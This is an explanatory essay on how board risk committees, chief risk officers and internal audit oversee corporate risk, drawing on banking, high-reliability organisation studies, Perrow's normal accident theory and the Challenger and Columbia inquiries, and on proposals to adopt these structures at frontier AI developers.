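# Board risk committees, chief risk officers and internal audit: from high-reliability organisations to frontier AI developers

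## What risk committees, chief risk officers and internal auditors do

Large companies commonly divide oversight of their risks among a board risk committee, a chief risk officer and an internal audit function. The committee is a group of directors who oversee the company's risks and the executives who manage them. The chief risk officer is the most senior executive responsible for measuring risk and challenging the people who take it. Internal audit is a team within the company that is independent of its executives. It reports to the board and tests whether risk management works. The arrangement is most familiar from banks and insurers. Researchers have more recently proposed it for frontier AI developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability.

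All three roles respond to a gap in information between a company's board and its executives. The board is legally responsible for overseeing risk and can replace the chief executive, but most directors have other jobs. *The Three Lines Model* (2020), from the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international association, starts from the problem that directors meet a few times a year and delegate the rest, which leaves the company's owners two steps away from what goes on inside it. Directors learn about daily operations mostly from executives, who usually gain from going ahead with the trade, the merger or the product. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) treats this as a principal-agent problem. The board (the principal) is responsible, while the executives (the agents) do the work, hold the information, and may tell the board what they think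 it wants to hear.

Zhivitskaya's doctoral thesis, *The practice of Risk Oversight since the Global Financial Crisis* (2015), examines how information reaches the board. She drew on interviews with 15 non-executive directors (directors who hold no management post) and spent 17 weeks inside an investment bank and an insurer, where she helped to prepare the packs of figures that directors read before a meeting. One director told her that "you're always less well-informed than the management". At the bank, analysts cut the data down by a fixed procedure, and more senior people had already decided what would get through. Some cutting is unavoidable, since no director can read every position on a trading floor, but it means that the managers whose decisions the board should question help decide what the board knows.

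### The three roles

Listed companies usually divide powers roughly as follows, though details vary between companies and countries. The chief audit executive heads internal audit.

| | Board risk committee | Chief risk officer | Chief audit executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides | How much risk the company will accept, subject to the full board | How to measure risk, what limits to propose, when to object to a business unit's plans | Which parts of the company to examine, and what to report about them |
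| Sees | Papers from management and the chief risk officer, plus whatever it asks for | Current figures from across the business | Any person, record or system, but only a selection in any one year |
| Answers to | The full board, and through it the shareholders | The chief executive, often with a second reporting line to the risk committee | The board, usually through its audit committee |
| Who can dismiss | The board can change the committee's members; shareholders can remove directors | The chief executive, unless the board has reserved that decision | The board, through its audit committee |

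The committee's main decision is how much risk, and what kind, the company is willing to run, which bankers call its risk appetite. A bank can express this as a ceiling on lending to borrowers of each credit grade, with a lower trigger that gives early warning. The chief risk officer's staff check lending against the ceilings and report any breach to the committee.

Of the three, the chief risk officer has the most awkward position. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for bank regulators, wants this officer to have "sufficient stature, independence, resources and access to the board" (quoted in Arndorfer and Minto, 2015, *The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions*). But an officer who reports to the board is still part of management. According to the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), anyone who sets limits and designs controls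 cannot also give an independent opinion on them. Pay also weakens the officer's independence, because companies typically reward chief risk officers with shares or options, whose value depends partly on growth.

Zhivitskaya saw one firm try to deal with this. Bonuses for its business and risk staff depended partly on the company's results, often for half the amount. Its internal auditors' pay did not, so an auditor who uncovered an expensive problem would not lose money by it. A new chief risk officer gave the risk staff the same terms as the auditors. A senior employee objected that risk managers exist to help the company make better decisions, and that good decisions should improve its results. The disagreement was over whether a risk manager is a partner of the business or a check on it, a question companies have never quite settled.

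In Schuett's terms, the chief risk officer reports the current level of risk to the board, and the chief audit executive tells the board how far it can believe that report. In an imaginary supermarket chain, the chief risk officer tells the board that the danger of food poisoning is low because every shop logs its refrigerator temperatures twice a day, and 99.6% of last quarter's readings fell within the safe range. The chief audit executive sends auditors to twelve shops. In five of them, staff fill in the whole day's log from memory at closing time. In another, the thermometer has not worked since March. The chief audit executive tells the board that the 99.6% figure deserves little trust and explains why, but does not estimate how many customers will fall ill.

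The term "internal audit" causes confusion because people outside corporate governance use it for any check that a company carries out on itself. A frontier AI developer, for example, usually has a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Employees who test whether a new model can help someone break into a computer network are doing internal audit only in the loose sense. An internal audit function would check whether the company ran every test its framework requires, whether the testers stood to gain from a reassuring result, and whether the board received an accurate account. It would report its findings directly to the board, not through the executives responsible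 for the model. From here on, "internal audit" means only this function.

### The Three Lines Model

Companies commonly coordinate these roles using the Three Lines Model, called the "Three Lines of Defence" until the IIA revised it in 2020. Its origin is uncertain. Schuett (2023), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, finds a similar scheme in a 1999 Basel Committee document and the first explicit mentions in 2003. The IIA issued its own version in 2013.

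The first line consists of the traders, sales staff and product teams who carry out the business. The IIA also includes support departments such as human resources. First-line staff have the basic responsibility for managing risk. They handle individual transactions every day, so they can build detailed controls into the work and catch mistakes early.

Risk managers, compliance officers, security specialists and the staff who validate financial models form the second line, with the chief risk officer at or near its head. They write risk policies, monitor whether the business units follow them, and challenge the units' decisions. How closely they should work with those units is an open question. Zhivitskaya borrows three possibilities from Paul Sweeting, a writer on financial risk: opposition, in which the business pursues profit and risk staff try to stop it; policing, in which risk staff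 set rules and check compliance; and partnership, in which risk staff sit among the business teams. The bank she observed aimed at partnership and wanted its central risk managers on the trading floor every week, but most of those she interviewed said they did not always have time. Risk managers who are rarely on the floor learn less about the business, though those who spend every day with traders may come to regard the traders' habits as normal.

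Internal audit is the third line. At least once a year, internal auditors identify which parts of the company carry the most residual risk (the risk that remains after controls are applied) and examine those parts first. Their checks are therefore periodic and selective, whereas the business units' own controls run continuously. Their independence depends on having access to any person or record they need, meeting the board without executives present, and having an audit committee oversee their hiring, dismissal and pay. If internal auditors take on a risk management task, someone else has to audit it.

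The IIA concludes that internal audit is "fully independent". Zhivitskaya is more doubtful, because the firm pays both its auditors and its risk managers, and in her account every unit ultimately answers to the chief executive, even if it also reports to a board committee. The IIA represents internal auditors, so it has an interest in the stronger claim. Giving the board control over dismissal protects an auditor from an angry executive, but it protects no one from a board that does not want to hear about problems.

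External auditors and regulators stand outside all three lines. An external audit is an examination of a company's controls or claims by an outside body. The most familiar example is an accounting firm's check of the annual accounts, which the law requires of most companies. Banks and insurers also answer to supervisory authorities with powers of their own. Outsiders are more independent than employees but usually know the company less well. Adding more checkers does not automatically make a board better informed. Directors who receive uncoordinated reports from compliance staff, quality controllers, internal auditors and external auditors can suffer what Schuett's article on internal audit calls "assurance fatigue", and can then miss gaps between the reports. Assurance here means an evidence-backed statement that a control works, made by someone other than the person in charge.

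The model has spread widely. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, which Schuett cites, 75% of those who knew the model said that their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey of 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the figure was 88%, and 96% among financial institutions. Both surveys relied on internal auditors describing their own employers, and a company can adopt the model on paper without changing how anyone behaves. None of the first-line employees Zhivitskaya spoke to described themselves as the first line, and they often did not know what the metaphor meant.

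Arndorfer and Minto set out four weaknesses, which later critics have largely repeated. Companies pay the first line for revenue and only secondarily for control. Risk managers may formally report to the board, but they deal with senior management day to day and can drift towards the risk-takers' views. They may also lack the skill to challenge a complex model, since the better-paid and more senior jobs are on the business side. Finally, internal auditors may examine the wrong areas, because the choice of what to examine depends on individual judgement.

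Two bank failures illustrate these points. At Société Générale, the trader Jérôme Kerviel held unauthorised positions for more than a year before the bank discovered them in 2008. Its back office and risk control departments noticed irregularities and questioned him repeatedly, but nobody challenged his lies forcefully enough. At UBS, which lost heavily on American mortgage securities in 2007, general reports to top management diluted the figures on the growing exposure. Internal auditors reviewed the critical trading desk and found weak controls, but they took months to finish their report. In both banks, people responsible for oversight noticed part of the problem but did not stop it, and formal reporting lines do not ensure that they will. These two cases do not show how many smaller losses the same departments prevented.

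Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018), in *Three Lines of Defence*, worry more generally that spreading responsibility for risk across several groups may weaken accountability, because each group can assume that another will catch the error. The British Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards had reached a similar view in 2013, writing of a "wholly misplaced sense of security". Davies and Zhivitskaya also call the model's effectiveness "untested". Schuett looked for studies of whether the model reduces risk and found none of high quality, although internal audit has been studied separately. He points out that nobody can run a randomised trial on the structure of companies, and that firms apply the model so differently that they are hard to compare. The case for the model as a whole therefore rests on its logic and its popularity, and that popularity may owe much to habit and encouragement from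 regulators.

Arndorfer and Minto would keep the three lines and add external auditors and supervisors as a fourth, which would regularly exchange information with internal audit. They acknowledge the danger that wider disclosure could change the behaviour of the people who have to disclose. The IIA's 2020 revision instead dropped the word "defence", emphasised roles more than lines, and allowed companies to blend first- and second-line roles while keeping internal audit separate. This answers the complaint that the old chart encouraged departments to work in isolation, but leaves the problem of incentives unchanged.

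### Two origins

The research behind these structures has two origins. One is corporate governance, especially in finance, which gave risk committees, chief risk officers and internal auditors their present form. Internal audit is the oldest of the three as an organised profession (the IIA dates from 1941). The other two became prominent after the financial crisis of 2007–2009. In February 2009 the British prime minister asked Sir David Walker, an adviser to the bank Morgan Stanley, to find out how the boards of failed banks had gone wrong. Walker's *A Review of Corporate Governance in UK Banks* (2009) traced critical failures at many of them to defective information flow and analytical tools, and to poor judgement in interpreting the information available. A European Commission paper of 2010 said that risk managers lacked the authority to curb risk-takers, and recommended a board risk committee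 and a chief risk officer who understood how the firm was organised.

The other origin is a body of field studies of crews in hazardous operations, including aircraft carriers and nuclear plants. The researchers wanted to know how some organisations, which they called high-reliability organisations, run a dangerous technology for long periods with far fewer serious failures than one would expect given how often they could fail. They watched the people who operate the equipment and wrote little about boards of directors.

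## Two theories of accidents in hazardous organisations

When the field studies began in the mid-1980s, most researchers who studied hazardous organisations had concluded that these organisations would eventually fail badly. The sociologist Charles Perrow had just argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will sooner or later produce a serious accident however carefully people run them. He called these accidents "normal" because they result from a system's complexity and from how tightly its parts depend on one another, not from one avoidable fault.

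Boards and risk officers can make a company much safer, if the field researchers are right, by changing who watches the work, who may halt it and what happens to people who admit mistakes. If Perrow is right, such changes help only slightly, and for a few technologies the main decision is whether to run them at all.

### The field studies

The political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin, all at the University of California, Berkeley, began the field studies in 1984. La Porte had been a Marine Corps pilot, and according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* he secured the team's places aboard two US Navy aircraft carriers. The team also studied civil air traffic control and the electricity grid of Pacific Gas & Electric, a Californian utility. In *How to Hunt a Very Reliable Organization* (2011), Rochlin puts air traffic control,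 nuclear power plants and carriers at the core of the project. In 1990 Roberts proposed that an organisation counts as high-reliability if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not.

Carriers pass that test despite high turnover. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, describe ships on which half the officers leave each year and almost the whole crew changes every forty months. The team followed two carriers, under four captains, through training and across the Pacific. They expected a steep, rule-bound military hierarchy and much of the time they found one, but flight operations worked differently. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck had the authority, and the duty, to suspend flying immediately if he saw danger. Superiors might review his judgement afterwards, but they would not punish him for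 being wrong and often congratulated him in public for being right. Sailors had this authority because an accident on a flight deck can happen before a message gets up the chain of command.

Planning for the next day's flying took longer and involved constant argument. Each officer resisted demands that would endanger his own unit and pressed other units for as much support as he could get. A senior officer settled the matter by direct order only if they deadlocked, which was rare. Rank still mattered, because a stable hierarchy gave officers less to gain by hoarding information or undermining one another.

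The crew checked each other's work when setting the arresting gear. A landing jet catches a cable stretched across the deck, and an engine below brakes the cable with a force that depends on the aircraft's weight and speed. If the crew sets the engine for too heavy an aircraft, it can pull the hook out of the tail. If they set it for too light a one, the aircraft can roll off the end of the deck into the sea. Each of the four engines has its own compartment and team, so all four can be wrong together only if the mistake comes from the control tower. As many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening as the settings go out. Experienced listeners wait for something that does not fit, rather than following every word, and react to it almost at once.

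By April 1987 aircraft had made 250,000 arrested landings on the USS *Enterprise*, which required about a million individual settings. The ship's records showed no aircraft lost because of a setting error. Senior deck crew estimated that six or seven serious errors had occurred across the whole fleet in twenty years, and from this the researchers put the rate of harmful mistakes at about one in a million. That rate rests partly on memory, and it excludes errors that someone caught in time, because nobody documented them.

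A ship has little room for spare staff, so the Navy found forms of redundancy that needed fewer extra people. Redundancy here means having a backup for when a person or unit fails. Most officers and many senior enlisted men could do several jobs besides their own. Some units normally worked below capacity so they could take over another unit's tasks. In the centre that directs the ship in combat, fairly junior officers made crucial decisions while a number of other people were "just watching".

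Rochlin and colleagues even attributed some of the crew's reliability to its high turnover. Almost everyone was teaching someone else, new officers questioned old habits, and long-serving chief petty officers defended the habits that worked. The researchers thought this protected the crew from the complacency that comes with a stable routine. But they acknowledged that useful innovations often disappeared when the people who had made them moved on.

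In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), La Porte and Paula Consolini described a related pattern in air traffic control, where the same people organised themselves differently as conditions changed. In quiet periods they followed rank and standard procedure. When traffic grew heavy, authority moved to whoever had the skill the problem required, and colleagues gathered behind a busy controller to watch the screen and point out conflicts. In an emergency they switched to roles they had rehearsed. This description may no longer hold everywhere, because *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World*, a 2024 study of air traffic control, reports a gap between the theory and current practice.

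In his 1993 account of Diablo Canyon, Pacific Gas & Electric's nuclear plant, the political scientist Paul Schulman described departments that used different technical models of the same equipment. They negotiated decisions because no department could impose its own view. Schulman called this variety of viewpoints "conceptual slack". It takes time, but it makes a mistaken theory about the plant less likely to go unchallenged.

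All this research lacks a good comparison. The team chose its sites because they already seemed reliable, and it had no matched group of less reliable carriers. Navy figures quoted by Flight Safety Australia show that aircraft losses fell from 776 in 1954 to seven in 2015. But those figures don't account for the number of flights, and in the years after 1946 the Navy also introduced angled decks, a better optical landing system and radar control of approaches. GAO's *Naval Aircraft Accidents During Launch And Recovery Operations*, a report by the US Congress's auditors, counted 730 Navy aircraft accidents in five and a half years during the 1970s, only 29 of them during launch or recovery on a carrier. The flight deck may well have been as reliable as the researchers believed, even though the Navy as a whole was having more than two aircraft accidents a week.

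The best comparison in the 1987 article came about by chance, when the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's workup, the training period before deployment, to save money. The crew had to finish training during a demanding ocean exercise. They managed, but the researchers judged that the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher, and morale suffered. One ship is weak evidence, but it supports the claim that the crew's performance depended on training that the Navy had to fund.

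### Five habits of attention

In 1999 the organisational scholars Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld argued that the carriers, control rooms and power plants shared a habit of attention, which they called "collective mindfulness". It combined a detailed awareness of what is going on with the ability to act on it, and they divided it into five processes.

The first is preoccupation with failure. People treat a small lapse or a near miss as evidence about the condition of the whole system, and they treat a long run of success as a danger. The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of the 1999 article, gives the example of a sailor who reported losing a tool on deck. A loose tool can wreck a jet engine, so his report led to the grounding of every aircraft, and he received a commendation. In another example from the article, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun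 sent champagne to a colleague who admitted he might have caused a missile failure. The admission spared the team an expensive search for a design fault that did not exist.

Reluctance to simplify means considering several explanations for longer than is comfortable, as the departments at Diablo Canyon did. Sensitivity to operations means paying close attention to what is happening now, as in the constant radio traffic during a carrier landing. The fourth process, commitment to resilience, rests on the assumption that some surprises will get past every precaution, so people learn to improvise and to do one another's jobs. On carriers this produced the reserve of officers who could step into a different post, and elsewhere it produced informal groups of experts that formed to solve a problem and then disbanded.

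The fifth process was first called "underspecification of structures" and later "deference to expertise". Decisions move to the person who knows most about the problem, whatever that person's rank. The air traffic controllers did this when traffic became heavy. This works only if junior people can act on what they notice without waiting for permission.

Weick and his colleagues presented these habits as an answer to Perrow. They argued that attentive people understand more of a complex system and, by interrupting a process, can loosen connections that would otherwise carry a failure from one part to the next. In *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe later recommended the five practices to ordinary businesses, with Enron as a warning. The practices may not transfer so easily, because the field studies describe habits found in organisations that were already doing well, and a company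 that copies them may lack the training, repetition or money behind them. *Revisiting high-reliability organizing* (2018) similarly criticises this scholarship for simplifying the processes that undermine its own recommendations.

### From the flight deck to the boardroom

Four lessons for governance follow fairly directly from the field studies. The first is to pay for redundancy, both spare capacity and second checks by people who understand the job they are checking. Managers looking for savings are likely to see both as waste. Extra checks can also fail in their own ways, for example when each checker relies on the other.

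The second lesson is to let junior staff stop work on their own authority. On the carriers, this right came with protection for anyone who raised an honest false alarm, and without that protection few people would use it. It also helped that stopping a landing caused little disruption, since the aircraft could usually circle and try again. An employee who halts a product launch may cost the company months of revenue, so a company that adopted the same rule would face far more pressure not to follow it.

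The third is rewarding people who report errors, which affects how a board should interpret incident counts. The 1999 article cites the management scholar Amy Edmondson, who found that better-led hospital nursing units reported more errors because their nurses felt able to speak openly. If a board pays managers for low incident counts, they will probably report fewer incidents, and the board may learn less about its real risks.

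The last lesson is to accept constant outside scrutiny. La Porte argued in 1996 that informed outsiders help keep such organisations reliable. American nuclear plants have resident government inspectors and also receive review teams from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry founded in 1979. Carriers face formal evaluations before they deploy. However, when the carrier with the shortened workup struggled through its exercise, the outside referees adapted their evaluation procedures to compensate.

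The same episode shows a limit of the research. A sailor could halt a landing, but he had no say over the length of the workup, which people far above him had cut. Roberts acknowledges in the opening chapter of *Organizing for Reliability* that the original studies examined subunits that did not necessarily represent the larger organisations they belonged to. Flight operations are one part of a carrier, which belongs to a task force within the Navy. We can therefore learn a lot from these studies about the people who handle the hazard, but very little about those who set budgets and deadlines, including boards.

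Rochlin and colleagues did warn about the Navy's upper levels, calling the Navy a "can-do" organisation that is reluctant to admit it is unready until matters are far into the danger zone. They also suggested that the *Enterprise* ran aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego, partly because the Navy had combined two exercises into a single difficult one. A crew that prides itself on coping can hide from its superiors how much harm their cost-cutting has done, so a board would need another way to find out.

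### Perrow's argument

Perrow developed his theory from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. It began when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left the valves on their pipes closed after maintenance, and a tag on the control panel covered one of the lights that would have shown this. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system until a relief valve opened, as designed, and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the command to close, but the operators assumed it had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Because one gauge suggested that the system held too much water, the operators cut back the emergency supply, and part of the reactor core melted.

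Each fault was minor and of a kind engineers expect. Nobody had foreseen the combination, and the operators could not detect it from their instruments. Perrow thought two properties of a system make such accidents inevitable.

The first is interactive complexity, which means that a system's parts affect one another in sequences that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. One component may serve several functions, so its failure spreads in several directions. In a linear system such as an assembly line, by contrast, a breakdown at one station has visible effects on the next.

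The second property is tight coupling, which means that steps must follow one another in a fixed order and at a fixed pace, with little slack in time, materials or people. Trouble in one place therefore reaches the next before anyone can intervene. The two properties can occur separately. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a problem in one department can usually wait a few days, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow placed nuclear plants high on both scales.

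Perrow's argument about authority is the part most relevant to governance. Complex systems need decentralised control, because only the people close to the equipment can work out what an unexpected combination of faults means, and they need freedom to investigate. Tightly coupled systems need centralised control, with people carrying out prescribed steps immediately and without argument, because there is no time for discussion and an improvised response in one place can cause damage elsewhere. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs both kinds of authority at once, and Perrow held that no organisation can provide them. Reorganising only moves the weakness, and adding safety devices doesn't solve the problem because each one makes the system more complex. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons but could tolerate and improve other risky systems,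 such as chemical plants and air travel.

The Berkeley group answered that real organisations switch between ways of working. A carrier crew obeys strict procedure one minute and defers to a junior specialist the next. That works when people can tell which situation they are in. The operators at Three Mile Island misjudged their situation, and their training led them to do the wrong thing. The sites the group studied may also have been easier cases than they first appear. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft about five miles apart, which Rochlin and colleagues describe as a deliberate margin in favour of safety. In Perrow's terms, that spacing makes the system less tightly coupled.

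### Nuclear weapons and the space shuttle

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. This was a hard case for Perrow's theory, because the armed forces had strong discipline, plenty of money and good reason to be careful, and no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion. Sagan searched military records and found a long series of close calls.

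Several false alarms date from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. One night a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. This also triggered alarms at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wrongly wired alarm gave the signal for fighters armed with nuclear weapons to take off. The pilots believed that war had begun, but an officer stopped them by driving onto the runway with his headlights flashing. A few days later, radar operators in New Jersey mistakenly reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida because a satellite came over the horizon while they were running a test tape that simulated such an attack.

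In 1968 a precaution created a danger. The Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that the crew could report whether the radar was still standing if contact with it failed. On 21 January one of these bombers caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. Their conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Sagan pointed out that if there had been one, commanders in the United States could have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, as they would in a Soviet attack.

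Sagan also added politics to Perrow's account. Units had reputations and careers to protect, so they played down close calls or described them as proof that the safeguards worked, and the Air Force learned less than it could have. This is a problem for the high-reliability view, which depends on people reporting errors honestly. Sagan concluded that the record fitted Perrow's theory better. High-reliability theorists can point to the officer on the runway, who noticed in time, roughly as they would predict. Since there was no accidental explosion, it is hard to tell from the record whether good organisation or good luck prevented one.

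The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986 because rubber seals, known as O-rings, failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. The official inquiry had suggested that managers under schedule pressure took a risk they knew to be unacceptable. Vaughan began with a similar suspicion, but in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she concluded that most of the people involved were following NASA's rules and had come to see the risk as acceptable. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the seals since the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Each time, they analysed the damage, found a reason to think the joint still had a margin of safety, and recorded it as an acceptable risk. The next case then looked normal if it was no worse than the last. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

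On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their data, which were incomplete. Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers, and NASA's most senior launch officials never heard about the argument. Zhivitskaya saw a milder version of the same problem at the investment bank, where staff reduced the information before it reached the directors.

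Vaughan's study poses a problem for the high-reliability view because NASA investigated small failures, recorded them and discussed them in formal reviews. But the people with a flight to prepare also decided, case by case, what counted as acceptable. Close attention to anomalies gives little protection if the standard for judging them can drift. The case also fits Perrow's theory imperfectly. His theory concerns baffling combinations of faults that unfold in minutes, whereas the seals were a known weakness that worsened over several years, with time to redesign the joint.

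### Can either theory lose the argument?

Sagan's book led to a direct exchange between the two camps in 1994. La Porte complained that Sagan had turned observations into an optimistic theory that the Berkeley group did not hold. In *A Rejoinder to Perrow*, La Porte and Rochlin insisted that they had never claimed good organisation could prevent every accident. They had asked how certain organisations perform as well as they do, and they regarded the necessary conditions as rare, expensive and easy to lose. On this reading the two theories are complementary, because normal accident theory explains why accidents happen and high-reliability theory explains why they do not happen more often. Perrow thought the theories did conflict, because the Berkeley group's findings encourage people to believe that they can run dangerous technologies safely.

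The rejoinder makes the high-reliability position more modest and harder to test. Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia (2009) concluded in *Human Relations* that neither theory can be shown to be false as it stands. If a complex, tightly coupled plant runs for forty years without a disaster, a supporter of Perrow can say that the accident has not happened yet, or that the plant was less tightly coupled than it seemed. If a high-reliability organisation has a disaster, its admirers can say that it had stopped being one. Neither theory gives an agreed way to measure its main terms before an accident.

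Even Three Mile Island can be read in two ways. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in 2001 that ordinary management failures were enough to explain it. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators cut back the emergency water, as would happen at Three Mile Island in 1979. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the company that built both reactors warned his colleagues that the same mistake could be much worse elsewhere, but new instructions did not reach Three Mile Island in time. The 1979 accident looks more foreseeable given that nearly the same combination of faults had occurred eighteen months earlier. That supports the researchers who trust in reporting and learning, though it also shows how easily a report can fail to get through a company.

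Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) found both theories inadequate and objected that each confuses reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires. A system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable losses, and it can be unsafe even when every component works as specified. NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, is an example. Its sensors most likely registered the jolt of the landing legs unfolding, and its software treated this as contact with the ground and shut down the engines while the craft was still well above the surface. The software did what its designers had asked of it, so adding backup computers running the same program would not have prevented the loss.

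Leveson and colleagues proposed treating safety as a problem of control. Each level of a system, from legislators and regulators through company management to operators, sets limits on the level below and needs accurate information back about whether those limits are working. This approach includes the senior managers and overseers whom the field studies left out. It also gives investigators specific failures to look for, such as a limit that nobody set or a report that never came back. It does not ensure that those at the top will be willing to hear what is reported.

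### What the *Columbia* investigators took from both

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle *Columbia* broke apart on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. During launch a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and punched a hole in the left wing. Foam had broken away on more than 80% of the 79 missions for which photographs existed, and although the original design requirements did not allow it, managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked three times for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain any. In its August 2003 report, the *Columbia* Accident Investigation Board noted that NASA had reversed the usual burden of proof by requiring engineers to show that the shuttle was unsafe, instead of requiring managers to show that it was safe.

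The Board drew on Vaughan's work and devoted a chapter to the parallels with *Challenger*. It thought neither theory of accidents fully explained the loss, but it used ideas from both to judge the shuttle programme. It took from the high-reliability researchers the importance of communicating openly, distrusting past success, and being able to work in both centralised and decentralised ways. Perrow's influence is clearest where the Board insisted that the shuttle was complex and risky, and that extra safety processes could add complexity and hide problems.

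The investigators then looked for organisations that handled comparable hazards better. One example was the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which began after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 and certifies that a submarine can keep out the sea and recover from flooding. The Navy had not lost a certified submarine since. In its submarine programmes, engineers with authority over technical requirements did not answer to the managers responsible for cost and schedule. At NASA, the shuttle programme controlled both the requirements and the waivers from them, and it paid for much of the safety work that was meant to check it. Separating these responsibilities addresses the failure Vaughan had described, in which people with a launch date to meet redefine what is normal. The comparison cannot prove that the separation caused the Navy's better record, since submarines and shuttles differ in many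 other ways.

The Board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority for the shuttle. The authority would own the technical standards, and only it could grant waivers from them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, analyse hazards across the whole system and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's schedule or costs.

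## The proposal to give AI developers the risk governance of banks

Since 2023, researchers who want stronger internal oversight at frontier AI developers have proposed that these companies set up a board risk committee, appoint a chief risk officer and hire internal auditors. They took this model mainly from banks and other large listed companies, whereas the *Columbia* investigators took theirs from the Navy's submarine engineers.

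Jonas Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, has made the case most fully. He divides a developer's problems into new and old ones. Developers have to invent methods for the new ones, because nobody yet knows how to make a powerful model behave reliably as intended or how to measure everything it could help a criminal to do. The old ones include boards that hear only what executives choose to tell them and risks that two departments each leave to the other. Companies in other industries already employ people to deal with these old problems, and Schuett urges developers to copy those companies "instead of reinventing the wheel". He accepts that this may not be enough, but calls it an obvious first step.

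The argument does not depend on proof that the structure works. In his 2023 article on the Three Lines Model, Schuett describes his reasoning as theoretical and reliant on "abstract plausibility considerations". He adds that even good evidence from banks might not apply to AI companies, because they do more research than most firms and their products can cause a wider range of harm. He therefore thinks developers should ask how to implement the model well, rather than whether it works in general. That is sensible advice for a manager, but it makes the proposal hard to refute, because its supporters can blame any failure on poor implementation.

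### Who would do what

In Schuett's sketch of an organisation chart for an AI company, research leads and product managers make up the first line, and each is responsible for the risks of the model or product they are building. They test the model, train it to refuse harmful requests and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. A single executive, such as the chief technology officer or the chief scientific officer, has ultimate responsibility. Schuett advises against dividing this responsibility between two executives, because each may then feel less responsible.

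The second line consists mainly of a risk management team under the chief risk officer, and of lawyers and compliance staff, who report to a chief legal or compliance officer. They challenge the researchers' decisions and supply expertise the researchers lack, for instance on what the law requires. Many developers also have teams for technical safety, ethics and policy. Schuett observes that these teams rarely regard risk management as their responsibility, and would generally leave them out of the second line.

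Internal auditors form the third line. Microsoft and Alphabet already employ internal auditors and risk managers, but Schuett finds that such teams at big technology companies mostly protect the company's own interests, such as avoiding lawsuits and bad publicity, and neglect harm to society. Microsoft and Alphabet would need to add AI specialists to their existing teams, while a smaller research company would need to create a team.

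Schuett expects this division of work to expose risks that nobody is managing. One could object that such risks are rare or minor. He replies that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, includes several cases graded moderate or severe. But he concedes that no public data show how many of those incidents happened because no team was responsible for the risk.

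### What specialists thought in 2023

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of specialists on what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do. Of the 92 people invited from AI companies, universities and civil society, 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. They rated up to 50 statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Twenty of the statements were optional, so some drew fewer answers.

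| Practice | Agreed somewhat or strongly | Answered "I don't know" | Number of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits of models | 98.0% | 0% | 51 |
| Outside audits of governance | 86.5% | 5.4% | 37 |
| Internal audit | 86.3% | 0% | 51 |
| Board risk committee | 81.1% | 10.8% | 37 |
| Chief risk officer | 78.9% | 10.5% | 38 |
| Enterprise risk management | 56.9% | 25.5% | 51 |

Enterprise risk management means managing all of a company's risks through one process. The authors suspect that many respondents had not heard of it.

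Agreement was high for nearly all the practices on the list. The average was 85.2%, with internal audit close to that figure and the other two bank structures slightly below it. Some of that shortfall reflects unfamiliarity, since 91% of respondents who gave an opinion supported a risk committee and 88% supported a chief risk officer. Employees of AI companies supported internal audit less than academics did (a mean of 1.12 against 1.73 on a scale from −2 to 2) and a risk committee more (1.61 against 1.00), but neither difference was statistically significant.

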